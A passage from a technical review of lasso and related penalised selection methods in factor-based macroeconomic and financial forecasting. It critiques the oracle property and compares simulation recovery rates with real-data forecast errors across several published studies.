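SCAD, MCP and the adaptive lasso appeal largely because of the *oracle property*. With a suitable penalty, selection is consistent and the estimates have the same large-sample distribution as least squares on the relevant factors alone. A forecaster could apparently do as well as someone who knew the relevant factors from the start.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, call this reasoning misguided. They prove that if a method estimates every truly zero coefficient as zero with probability tending to one, its worst-case mean squared error, measured in squared standard errors, grows without limit as the sample grows, while that of least squares stays bounded.

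To prove this, suppose a factor's true coefficient is d standard errors, so that it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. No test can reliably tell this coefficient apart from zero. A method that almost always estimates zero when the true coefficient is zero must therefore almost always estimate zero here too, with a squared error of d² in units of squared standard errors. Since d can be any number, the worst error in these units has no upper limit.

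The objection also applies to refitting once the cutoff rises with the sample size. The table continues the earlier example in which lambda falls at the rate T^(−1/4).

| T | Cutoff | Worst mean squared error after refitting | True coefficient where it occurs, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 6,400 | 4 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 102,400 | 8 | 42 | 7.0 |

In the last row, refitting does worst on a factor seven standard errors from zero, which it drops in 84% of samples.

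Leeb and Pötscher also reran one of Fan and Li's simulations, in which SCAD had done well with three nonzero coefficients and five zeros. When they moved the five zeros slightly away from zero, SCAD's worst error was about twice that of least squares in samples of 60 observations and about three times in samples of 960. Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, raise the same objection to the adaptive lasso. They find that its distribution is typically far from normal, even in large samples, and prove that no method can reliably estimate that distribution from the data. Standard errors based on the oracle property can therefore be badly wrong when a coefficient is near the cutoff.

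Proofs of the oracle property tend to assume that real effects are well separated from zero. Medeiros and Mendes, for example, require every non-zero coefficient to be at least a constant divided by the number of relevant variables. When that number is fixed, the condition rules out coefficients that stay near the cutoff as the sample grows. Defenders of the oracle property can answer that real effects are often well separated from zero, but I expect few macroeconomic forecasters to be confident that their factors satisfy the condition.

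Selection can be useful without the oracle property. Belloni and Chernozhukov's bounds for refitting allow for missed factors and don't require the coefficients to be well separated from zero. The bounds are compatible with Leeb and Pötscher's objection, because the worst squared error grows roughly with the square of the cutoff, and a cutoff near √(2·log p) produces the factor of log p already in the bounds on squared error. Leeb and Pötscher say that some shrinkage will typically help when a model is large relative to the sample, but they doubt that setting coefficients to zero is a good way to achieve it.

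The worst-case error is also limited if the forecaster doesn't raise the cutoff as data accumulate. In Leeb and Pötscher's simulation with a penalty range that did not grow in this way, SCAD's worst error was still about twice that of least squares, but it no longer increased with sample size. Compared with least squares, refitting at a cutoff of 2 adds at most about 1.5 squared standard errors of error for a borderline factor and removes about 0.74 for each useless factor, so two useless factors almost offset one borderline factor. At a cutoff of 8, it takes about 41 useless factors to offset one borderline factor.

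## Simulations: how often the right factors are found

The exact results so far treat the factors as known, but a forecaster has only estimates of them. Simulation can test the whole procedure, including the estimation of the factors. The researcher invents the factors, the panel and the true coefficients, runs the method on many artificial samples, and counts how often the lasso keeps exactly the right factors. This count is impossible with real data because nobody knows the true coefficients. However, the results hold only for data like the simulated data.

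### Three useful candidates and one useless one

Gao and Tsay built panels of 250 to 500 series from two independent factors. Only 30 to 60 of the series responded to the factors, so these were *weak factors*, meaning factors that move only a small share of the observed series. The next month's target equals 6 times the first factor, plus 3 times the second, minus 5 times last month's value of the first, plus noise with a variance of one. The lasso chose among four candidates, the two factors and their lags. Only the lag of the second factor was useless.

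The table shows how often the lasso recovered the non-zero coefficients in 100 samples. T is the number of periods and N the number of series.

| Series that respond to the factors | T = 100, N = 250 | T = 200, N = 250 | T = 200, N = 400 | T = 300, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94% | 94% | 86% | 66% |
| 50 | 90% | 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 40 | 87% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| 30 | 92% | 95% | 89% | 87% |

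With 250 series, doubling the number of periods raised the recovery rate in three rows and left it unchanged in the fourth. Adding 150 uninformative series at T = 200 lowered the rate in every row. The last column has the most periods but also the most series, and its average recovery rate, 80%, is the lowest of the four columns.

Extra series that don't respond to the factors make the estimated factors worse. In a separate experiment with 20 informative series and no lasso, Gao and Tsay found that enlarging the panel from 300 to 500 series raised the RMSFE of an ordinary principal-components forecast from 1.26 to 1.64. The RMSFE of their method, which uses the target to construct the factors, rose only from 1.19 to 1.24. Hou, Gao and Tsay (2026), in *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors*, analyse the same problem for panels arranged in rows and columns, such as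 indicators by country. They use the target to find the informative rows and columns before extracting factors, and report that this substantially improves the estimated factors in simulations with weak signals.

Weak factors can't explain the lowest figure in the table, though, because that 66% comes from the row with the most informative series. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the figure's standard error is about five percentage points.

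Selection is also harder to score when the factors are estimated rather than known, because principal components recover the factors as a group, and each component can be a mixture of several factors. Suppose the true coefficients on two factors are 3 and 0, and the components turn out to be the sum and the difference of the factors, each divided by √2. Both components then have a coefficient of 2.12, so there is no irrelevant component to drop. To avoid this, Gao and Tsay rotate the estimated factors to align with the true ones before they run the lasso. The rotation appears to use the true loadings, which a forecaster with real data wouldn't have, so the recovery rates are probably higher than they would be in practice.

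### The same lasso, tuned for prediction

Leng and colleagues proved that a lasso tuned for accuracy seldom selects exactly the right regressors. The success rates in their simulations are far lower. They used observed regressors instead of estimated factors. One model had a useful regressor with a coefficient of 1 and a useless one. The other had two useful regressors, with coefficients of 3 and 1.5, and two useless ones. In each of 100 samples per setting, they chose the lambda that gave the most accurate fit. The ranges below cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbouring regressors.

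| Observations | Right model, one useful and one useless | Right model, two useful and two useless |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16–26% | 15–20% |
| 400 | 23–27% | 9–15% |
| 4,000 | 21–24% | 15–20% |

The theorem gives a 25% rate of finding the right factors in the smaller model. For the larger model with uncorrelated regressors, the earlier condition for several strong factors gives about 11%, and the simulated rates were 15%, 9% and 15%. The lasso was still more accurate than least squares, with a squared error 46% to 67% as large.

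These rates are much lower than those of Gao and Tsay, and neither signal strength nor the number of useless regressors explains the difference. With 4,000 observations, a coefficient of 1 has a t statistic of about 63 here. In the factor experiment, the smallest useful coefficient would have a t statistic of about 42 at T = 200 if the factors were known. The factor experiment has one useless regressor, and there are one or two here.

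The choice of lambda can explain the whole gap. Suppose the four candidates in the factor experiment were known and orthonormal. A lasso with a fixed cutoff of 2 would almost always keep the three useful ones and would drop the useless one 95% of the time. If the forecaster chose lambda for accuracy in each sample, as Leng and colleagues did, the lasso would find the right set in only one sample in six. Gao and Tsay do not say how they chose lambda in their experiment, but their rates look like those of a fixed cutoff. A rate of 94% corresponds to a cutoff of about 1.9, and 66% to a cutoff just below 1.

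The lasso's failures in Gao and Tsay's simulations more likely come from keeping the useless candidate than from dropping a useful one. They describe their score as recovery of the non-zero coefficients, which could mean only that the lasso kept the three useful candidates. But those candidates have t statistics of about 30 or more even at T = 100, so a score defined that way should be close to 100% in every cell. If success also requires dropping the useless candidate, choosing at random whether to drop it would score 50%.

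In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Penalized Regression Methods*, Smeekes and Wijler (2016) varied both the tuning method and the number of useless regressors. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 observations in which five observed variables had a coefficient of 1 and the rest had a coefficient of 0. They chose lambda either by cross-validation, with each test set later than the data used for estimation, or by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC penalty per coefficient is log(T), or 4.6 for T = 100, compared with 2 for the Akaike criterion. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the five useful variables when the candidates were uncorrelated.

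| Candidates | Lasso, BIC | Lasso, cross-validation | Adaptive lasso, BIC | Adaptive lasso, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 14% | 84% | 52% |
| 50 | 12% | 4% | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 7% | 2% | 38% | 15% |

Every method kept all five useful variables in every sample, so all the failures came from keeping extra ones. With 100 candidates, the cross-validated lasso kept 20 variables on average. BIC did better because it penalizes each variable more heavily, but the lasso's shrinkage still lowered the selected lambda. A t test with the cutoff that BIC implies, about 2.15, would select exactly the right five of ten orthonormal candidates in roughly 85% of samples. The adaptive lasso, which shrinks strong coefficients less, comes close to that rate, while the plain lasso selects exactly those five in 27% of samples.

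Correlation between candidate factors made selection harder. With 50 candidates and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, the rate of finding the right factors under BIC fell from 12% to 5% for the lasso and from 64% to 42% for the adaptive lasso.

### Factors of unequal strength

Tu and Gao (2025), in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated a harder case, with 500 series and only 100 periods. Their method keeps the series most correlated with the target, rescales each by its slope in a regression of the target on that series, extracts components and runs the lasso on them. They invented three targets, each with a noise variance of one:

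- Target A depends on four factors, with coefficients of 1, 0, 2 and 5.
- Target B depends only on the fourth of those factors, with a coefficient of 5.
- Target C depends on the first of two factors, with a coefficient of 1 on its current value and 0.7 on its previous value.

The simulations also varied how strongly each factor moves the panel. In the table, a "weak" factor still moves all 500 series, but it contributes about 1/22 as much to their variance as it would at full strength, and a "very weak" factor contributes about 1/144 as much. The last two columns show how often the lasso identified the non-zero coefficients in 100 samples, first using every series and then using only the 10% most correlated with the target.

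| Target | Factor strengths | All series | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All strong | 55% | 81% |
| A | All weak | 46% | 65% |
| A | Only the useless factor weak | 96% | 98% |
| A | Only the useless factor strong | 28% | 17% |
| B | All strong | 40% | 99% |
| B | All weak | 35% | 97% |
| B | Only the useful factor weak | 100% | 91% |
| C | Both strong | 99% | 100% |
| C | Useful factor weak, useless one strong | 26% | 28% |
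| C | Useful factor very weak, useless one strong | 75% | 2% |

Weakening all the factors together made little difference when the method used every series, but changing their relative strength made a large difference. A likely reason is the mixing described above. Components separate two factors well only if the factors explain clearly different shares of the panel's variance, and rescaling the series changes those shares. That would explain why, for target C, recovery with all the series was worse when the useful factor was weak than when it was very weak.

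Screening the series first helps when the useful factors are at least as strong as the useless ones. When a useless factor dominates the panel, strict screening can remove the few series that reflect the useful one. For target C with a very weak useful factor, strict screening cut recovery from 75% to 2%.

High recovery rates do not always mean the estimated factors are good. Tu and Gao also report the distance between the estimated and the true factors. If both sets have unit length, a distance near 1 means the estimates miss at least one true factor almost completely. For targets B and C, the distance stays near 1.1 whether recovery is 2% or 100%. For target B, missing a factor does no harm if it is one of the three useless ones. But for target C, the recovery rate is 96% even when both factors are so weak that together they explain less than 2% of the variance of a typical series. I would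 not conclude much from a recovery rate like that.

They compared their method's forecasts with those from factor methods, penalised regressions on the original series and machine-learning methods such as random forests. The table gives the RMSFE for target A.

| Method | All strong | Only the useless factor weak | Only the useless factor strong | All weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, scaling, components, lasso | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
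| Scaling and components | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary components | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Adaptive lasso on the series | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| Lasso on the series | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Random forest | 1.67 | 1.56 | 2.98 | 2.51 |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most here, because those methods differ only in the screening and the lasso. The gain is at most 4%, and the table doesn't separate the lasso's contribution from the screening's. The comparison also favours the full method, because Tu and Gao report that method's results at whichever screening threshold forecast best.

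The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so even a forecaster who knew the true factors and coefficients would have an RMSFE of about 1 on average. The best methods have RMSFEs below that, which suggests that the figures were computed from few samples. Each sample has only 20 test forecasts, so chance alone moves its RMSFE by about 16%. Differences of a few percent may therefore be luck, but the gap between the factor methods and the lasso on the original series is too large to be explained by chance.

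For target C, including lags mattered more than anything else. A forecast that doesn't use the factor's previous value can't on average have an RMSFE below about 1.22. The RMSFE was between 1.16 and 1.29 when the method used only current values, and between 0.89 and 1.07 when it included lags.

### The lasso on the original series when factors drive the data

If a few factors drive both the panel and the target, every series carries some information about them, and a method that keeps only a few series should forecast badly. Smeekes and Wijler tested this with 50 series and one factor. The table gives mean squared forecast errors relative to those of a regression on one principal component, which matches the true number of factors.

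| Data | Components, number chosen by a criterion | Least squares on all series | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated noise | 1.01 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Uncorrelated noise, 40% of series unrelated to the factor | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Correlated noise, 40% of series unrelated to the factor | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the lasso's error was 23% higher than the single component's, although the lasso kept only 14 of the 50 series. Series driven by the same factor are close substitutes, so a few can represent the factor reasonably well. With four factors, the gap in error was 25%.

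The lasso's large advantage in the last row does not come from selection, since ridge regression, which drops nothing, did equally well, and plain least squares did nearly as well. In this design, the part of each series that the factor doesn't explain has a variance of 8 instead of 1, and neighbouring series share much of it, so a single principal component captured only 41% of the factor's variation. But alternately adding and subtracting neighbouring series cancels almost all of this shared noise. A regression on the original series can find this combination because it uses the target, whereas principal components tend to pick up the noise. Smeekes and Wijler conclude that penalised regression is more robust when the factor model's assumptions fail. That seems fair, though noise in real data may not cancel so easily.

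A newer simulation, in *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025), is less favourable to the lasso. It uses four factors and compares the lasso on the original series with principal components, ridge regression and a new method related to ridge. With strong factors, principal components were the benchmark and the new method came close to them. With weak factors, principal components did poorly and the new method was usually best. The lasso was unsuitable even in the weak-factor designs, where only four coefficients were large.

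### How strong a signal to expect

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2020), in *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?*, ran the broadest comparison of the lasso with methods that don't shrink the coefficients. Their predictors are ordinary variables, not estimated factors. They varied the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the noise, which the factor studies mostly hold fixed. The ratio ranged from 0.05, where the best possible forecast explains 5% of the target's variance, to 6, where it explains 86%. They tuned every method on a separate validation sample.

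The lasso predicted better than best-subset selection when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and worse when it was very high. The relaxed lasso, which tunes the amount of shrinkage separately from the selection of variables, was the best overall. It performed about as well as the lasso at low ratios and nearly as well as best-subset selection at high ones.

In the preprint *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), the best subset overtook the lasso at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations and ten predictors, five of them useful. With 500 observations and 100 predictors, again five of them useful, it overtook the lasso at about 0.42. At these ratios, the useful coefficients were roughly 3.3 and 4.3 standard errors from zero, respectively. With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, the best subset often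 never overtook the lasso, although the time limit on the search may have worsened its results.

Hastie and colleagues scored the methods on how well they predict, and they warn that scoring them on how well they find the true variables might rank them differently. The lasso kept many more variables than the other methods, because the sparser fits on its path shrank the useful coefficients too much to predict well. The relaxed lasso avoided this except when the signal was weak. The four methods did not differ much in the share of variance they explained.

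In their experience, models of noisy observational data rarely explain half the variance, 20% may be more typical, and 86% is "unheard of". By that standard, the factor simulations are very easy. The factors explain 99% of the target's variance in Gao and Tsay's lasso experiment, and they explain 97%, 96% and 60% of the variance of Tu and Gao's three targets.

Under the formulas for known orthonormal factors, the chance of selecting exactly the right three of the four candidates is 95% when their coefficients are 6, 3, −5 and 0, the cutoff is 2 and T = 200. It falls to 66% when the coefficients are shrunk in proportion until the factors explain 20% of the variance, and to 32% when T is also reduced to 100. The usual mistake then changes from keeping the useless candidate to dropping the weakest useful one.

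## Forecasts of real economic and financial series

With real data, a forecaster can check whether selecting factors lowers the forecast error, but not whether the selected factors are the ones that drive the target. A lower error doesn't show that they are, because the lasso usually selects some irrelevant factors when its penalty is set to give the best forecasts.

Even the comparison of errors is uncertain, because test periods are short. If two methods make normal errors that are independent over time and have a correlation of rho with each other, the standard error of the ratio of their RMSFEs over n test forecasts is about √((1 − rho²)/n). Two factor forecasts of the same series tend to have large errors in the same months, so rho might be 0.95. The standard error would then be 3.2% with 96 quarters and 2.7% with 138 months, so a gap of 2% or 3% on one series could easily be due to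 chance.

### Five components against fifty

Stock and Watson (2012) tested whether principal components beyond the first few improve forecasts. They forecast 143 quarterly US series for 1985 to 2008, using only the latest 100 quarters of data for each forecast. Their benchmark was least squares on the first five components. The other methods started from 50 components and dropped or shrank some according to their t statistics, with cutoffs and other settings tuned by cross-validation. *Bayesian model averaging* combines forecasts from many subsets of the components and gives more weight to subsets with more support from the data. The *logit* method multiplies each coefficient by a smooth S-shaped function of its t statistic.

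The table gives the median RMSFE over the 143 series, relative to the five-component forecast.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Two quarters | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Least squares on 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |
| t test | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| Logit | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |

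At the median, every method that started from 50 components forecast less accurately than using five components without shrinkage. For the t test, the earlier formulas give a loss close to the one observed. Suppose the first five components are strong and the other 45 are useless. With 100 observations and sigma = 1, least squares on the right five adds 0.05 to the expected squared error. A t test with a cutoff of 2 adds 0.17, because some useless components pass the test, and its RMSFE is about 5% higher than that of least squares. This match doesn't prove that the later components were useless, since a t test also loses accuracy when it drops weak but useful ones.

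In the same example, the lasso does best with a cutoff of about 1.1 and adds 0.165, almost the same as the t test. Stock and Watson tried several flexible multipliers, but not the lasso's, and concluded that no fixed linear function of the components is likely to beat the first few systematically. There is little reason to expect the lasso to be an exception.

The methods put a lot of weight on later components. Stock and Watson squared the multipliers on 100 components, using the full sample from 1960 to 2008, and calculated the first five components' share of the total. They left out series for which a method gave almost no weight to any component. For the median series, the share was 43% for the t test, 36% for bagging and 22% for Bayesian averaging.

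A large weight on later components is weak evidence that they matter. For a quarter of the series, Bayesian averaging put at most 5.1% of its squared weight on the first five components. Equal multipliers on all 100 would put 5% there, so in these cases the method hardly selected anything. For the S&P 500 share index, most of the shrinkage methods gave most components a multiplier of 0.1 to 0.2, and none of them forecast better than the first five components alone. For total employment, by contrast, the methods gave substantial weight only to components with t statistics above about 3.2, nearly all of which were among the first few.

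A few groups of series seemed to benefit from the later components. For inventories and new orders one quarter ahead, the median RMSFE under Bayesian averaging was 8% below the benchmark's. It was 3% below at two quarters and 2% above at four. For real wages in goods-producing industries two quarters ahead, errors were 7% to 8% below the benchmark's in full-sample cross-validation, but the rolling forecasts showed no such gain.

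Factor forecasts helped little in the unusually calm years from 1985 to 2008. At horizons of two and four quarters, the five-component forecast beat an autoregression for fewer than half of the series. When Stock and Watson used cross-validation to include the more volatile years before 1985, the five components did much better against the autoregression, but the ranking of the other methods relative to the five components hardly changed.

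### The lasso and a factor forecast that failed

Gao and Tsay ran the lasso on factors. They used 123 monthly US series from July 1962 to December 2019 and kept the last 20%, the 138 months from July 2008, for testing. They used the target to build their factors, and compared these with ordinary components, with and without lags, and with *scaled* components, which are extracted from series rescaled by their slopes, as in Tu and Gao's simulations.

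The most striking result is for the change in unemployment four months ahead. Least squares with six factors gave an RMSFE of 4.783, and the lasso reduced it to 1.914. But ordinary components did slightly better than the lasso, with an RMSFE of 1.890 with lags and 1.906 without, and a simple autoregression was close behind at 2.035.

The next table shows all their lasso results for the macroeconomic targets, each with six candidate factors. "Lags" is the number of months of data, including the current month, used to compute the factors. The last column gives the lowest error among the three alternatives and the autoregressions.

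| Target | Months ahead | Lags | Least squares | Lasso | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4 | 2 | 4.783 | 1.914 | 1.882 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 3 | 4.986 | 1.881 | 1.882 |
| Unemployment | 5 | 2 | 4.774 | 1.924 | 1.931 |
| Consumer prices | 4 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Consumer prices | 4 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Consumer prices | 5 | 2 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 4 | 2 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
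| Manufacturing and trade sales | 5 | 3 | 0.317 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

If the lasso had found signal that the other methods missed, its errors should be clearly lower than theirs. Only the fifth row comes close, with an error about 6% lower. In the other rows, the lasso improves a failed forecast to about the accuracy that simpler methods reached without it.

The improvement is far too large for ordinary overfitting to explain, although Gao and Tsay see it as confirmation that the larger models were overfitted. Six coefficients estimated from about 550 months add roughly 1% to the expected squared error, or 0.5% to the RMSFE, but the least-squares error for unemployment was two and a half times the lasso's. Moreover, Gao and Tsay's method did even worse with a single factor, where its error was 8.769 at the same horizon.

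A few very large forecast errors are a more likely cause. A single error about 27 times the lasso's typical error would account for the whole gap between 4.783 and 1.914. The test period begins just before the worst of the financial crisis, when some series, such as bank reserves, moved far more than they had earlier in the sample. A factor that loads on such a series can produce an absurd forecast, and the lasso can prevent this by dropping the factor or shrinking its coefficient. If this is what happened, limiting extreme values in the data might have worked as well.

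Gao and Tsay report lasso errors only where their unpenalised method forecast less accurately than a competing method. For unemployment one month ahead, least squares on six of their factors had an error of 1.594, against 1.707 for the best competing method. They report no lasso error for this forecast, so we don't know whether the lasso's bias would have made it worse. The results therefore don't show whether forecasters should use the lasso routinely, when they don't yet know which forecasts the unpenalised method will do worse on.

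### Chinese prices and share returns

Tu and Gao report both lasso and least-squares errors, whether or not the lasso helped. They used 54 monthly Chinese series from November 1996 to December 2019 and tested on the last 78 months, from July 2013. They forecast share returns, share price volatility, consumer prices and producer prices one to three months ahead, which gives 12 comparisons for each way of building the factors.

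| Factors | Lasso error lower | Equal | Lasso error higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary components | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Scaled components | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Components of screened series | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Components of screened and scaled series | 12 | 0 | 0 |

For the last three kinds of factor, the lasso lowered the error by a median of about 3%. The largest gain was in forecasting volatility three months ahead with screened series, where the RMSFE fell from 1.156 to 0.885. With ordinary components, the lasso raised the error for consumer prices one month ahead from 0.762 to 0.787.

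Selection could improve forecasts more here than in the US data, because the first estimation sample had only 200 months and the lasso started with as many as 30 factors. Least squares on 30 useless factors would add about 15% to the expected squared error. But Tu and Gao ran least squares on usually only a few factors, chosen by a rule based on a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. The lasso's advantage may therefore come partly from having more factors to choose from, and least squares on ten or fifteen of them might have achieved some of the same improvement.

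Which method forecasts better can also depend on the number of candidate factors. Tu and Gao report lasso errors for seven pool sizes between 5 and 30 factors. For consumer prices one month ahead with ordinary components, the lasso error of 0.787 comes from a pool of 25 factors. With a pool of 10, the error is 0.720, well below that of least squares.

Judging from their tables, Tu and Gao seem to have chosen the pool sizes partly with hindsight. The sizes in the main comparison differ between targets and horizons. In six of the eight cases that can be checked, the size is the one at which their preferred method had its lowest error in the test period. That method runs the lasso on two sets of factors together, one built with lags and one without. A forecaster in 2013 could not have known which size would be best, so the reported errors are probably too low. The effect looks modest for most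 targets. For producer prices one month ahead, the preferred method's error ranges from 0.514 to 0.536 across the seven sizes.

Tu and Gao's results favour running the lasso on factors rather than on the original series. The lasso on screened and scaled factors had a lower error than the lasso on the 54 series in 11 of 12 comparisons, by between less than 1% and 5%, and an equal error in the other. None of these comparisons includes an autoregression, which is often hard to beat when forecasting prices.

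### Selecting series instead of factors

Bai and Ng select series before they extract components. They forecast changes in US consumer price inflation from March 1970 to December 2003, and reselect the series every month. The table gives the mean squared error (not its root) relative to that of an autoregression with four lags.

| Months ahead | Components of all 132 series | Components of 30 selected series | Five selected series, used directly | Selected series used directly, number set by BIC |
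|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 6 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.597 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.754 |
| 24 | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.646 | 0.692 |

Extracting components from 30 selected series instead of all 132 lowered the mean squared error by 4% to 7%, equivalent to a 2% to 3% reduction in root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE). Putting a handful of selected series directly into the regression lost most of this gain and did much worse two years ahead. The components average across the 30 series, so the forecast depends less on whether any one of them was the right choice.

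Selection did not improve forecasts in every period. For industrial production twelve months ahead, it cut the mean squared error relative to the autoregression from 0.247 to 0.201 in the 1970s and from 0.846 to 0.692 in the 1980s. In the 1990s it raised the relative error from 1.055 to 1.423, so the autoregression was more accurate. Total employment shows the same pattern. Personal income and retail sales were often easier to forecast from a few selected series than from components.

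The selected series also kept changing. For inflation twelve months ahead, the BIC chose about 13 series on average, but no series was chosen in more than 80% of the months, and only three were chosen in more than 60%. Bai and Ng argue that selection helps partly because changing the series lets the forecast adapt when the economy changes. The lasso also changes its selection frequently when it chooses among near-duplicates, and the forecast errors don't show which explanation is right. Fosten later used the lasso in this way for macroeconomic forecasts, and his version consistently survived a procedure that eliminates methods with significantly larger errors than the rest.

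Padha and Lee (2025), in *Forecasting Using Supervised Factors and Idiosyncratic Elements*, combine factors and the lasso differently. They start with the *three-pass regression filter*, which uses the target to estimate only the factors relevant to it. They then regress each series on the estimated factor and use the lasso to select which of the residuals, the series-specific components, to add to the factor forecast. The factor itself stays in the forecast without a penalty.

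The forecasts cover four quarterly US series, one to four quarters ahead. The first estimates use data from 1963 to 1997, and the forecasts end in 2019. The score is the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of a method's mean squared error to that of a simple benchmark, so a negative value means the method did worse than the benchmark. The effect of the target's own lags was removed beforehand, so the score measures only what the other series add.

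| Target | Quarters ahead | Filter alone | Filter and lasso | Lasso on the original series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 | 4.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| GDP | 4 | 17.6% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| Exports | 1 | −2.2% | 6.7% | −1.9% |
| Exports | 4 | 7.4% | 59.0% | 52.6% |
| Housing starts | 1 | −27.6% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Housing starts | 4 | −14.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| GDP deflator | 1 | 0.8% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
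| GDP deflator | 4 | −0.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% |

Adding the lasso step lowered the RMSFE of one-quarter-ahead GDP forecasts by about 7%. The filter with the lasso was best in nine of the 16 combinations of target and horizon, ordinary components with the lasso in five, and the lasso alone in two.

These are the largest gains from the lasso in the macroeconomic studies discussed here, apart from Gao and Tsay's rescued forecasts. They may still be weak evidence that series-specific information improves forecasts. Padha and Lee used a single factor throughout, because their criterion for ordinary components selected one. If the panel has more factors, as McCracken and Ng found in similar data, the others remain in the leftovers, where the lasso can pick them up by selecting the series they affect. A comparison with a lasso on five or ten factors would show how much of the gain comes from these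 omitted factors.

*Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) compares methods of forecasting inflation from 200 candidate macroeconomic series. In one set of forecasts, the lasso used the *one-standard-error rule*, which picks a stricter penalty than the one with the smallest validation error. It selected none of the 200 series, and the out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.5% to 17%, depending on how past inflation entered the forecast. With the less strict penalty and a preliminary step based on principal components, the lasso selected between 13 and 31 series on average, and the R² ranged from −316% to 6%. These figures come from only 36 forecast dates, so one or two bad forecasts could be responsible for the worst R² values.

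### Asset returns

Selection has not made share prices much easier to forecast. In Stock and Watson's study, no method that started from 50 components beat either the five components or the autoregression in forecasting share prices one quarter ahead. Gao and Tsay's factors forecast the return on the S&P 500 one month ahead about as well as ordinary components did, but they forecast the change in its volatility better than every competing method.

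Penalties on components have been more useful for a related question, why some shares earn more on average than others. In *Shrinking the cross-section*, Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2020) estimate a *stochastic discount factor*, a weighted sum of portfolio returns that is meant to account for these differences. The candidate portfolios are built from company characteristics, such as size or past returns. They apply both an absolute and a squared penalty to the weights on either the portfolios or the portfolios' principal components.

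Because the components are uncorrelated, each weight again has its own formula. If component j has average return m_j and variance v_j, its weight is

sign(m_j)·(|m_j| − gamma_1/2)₊/(v_j + gamma_2),

where gamma_1 is the absolute penalty and gamma_2 the squared one. With no penalty the weight is m_j/v_j. The squared penalty multiplies this by v_j/(v_j + gamma_2). At gamma_2 = 1, a component with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. The absolute penalty also favours components with a large variance. The standard error of m_j is √(v_j/T), so the cutoff in standard errors is √T·gamma_1/(2·√v_j), which rises as the variance falls.

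In a forecasting regression, this preference for high-variance components was a side effect of not rescaling them, and it could remove useful factors. Kozak and colleagues prefer high-variance components deliberately, for an economic reason. A component with a high average return and almost no variance would offer investors a large profit at little risk, and competition should eliminate such opportunities. A high estimated return on a low-variance component is therefore more likely to be noise.

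They find that a few characteristics-based factors, such as those in the popular four- and five-factor models, cannot adequately summarise the differences in average returns, but a relatively small number of principal components can do so quite well. Whether a short list of factors is enough therefore depends on the candidates it is drawn from. This supports selecting among components, but the squared penalty also contributes to the result, so it can't be credited to the lasso alone. The result concerns long-run averages and is not a forecast of next month's return.

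### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

The test periods in Gao and Tsay, Tu and Gao, and Padha and Lee all end in 2019. The last two deliberately exclude the pandemic as an exceptional period. Their results therefore show how the methods perform in more ordinary times.

Extreme months are a particular problem for selection by t statistics. Suppose a factor with unit variance over 400 months takes the value 15 in one of them. That month contributes 225 of the factor's total sum of squares of 400, so the factor's coefficient depends mostly on the target's value following that month. Its t statistic can pass any reasonable cutoff even if the relationship doesn't hold in the other 399 months.

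The useful predictors may have changed around the pandemic. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) uses the target to select predictors before extracting factors. Before the pandemic, the gaps between long and short interest rates and between risky and safe ones dominated the selection for GDP, industrial production, unemployment and US share prices. Afterwards, measures of activity in Japan and of share turnover in Taiwan became more prominent. The paper interprets the change as a structural break around March 2020. That may be right, but unstable selection among correlated predictors could produce a similar pattern.

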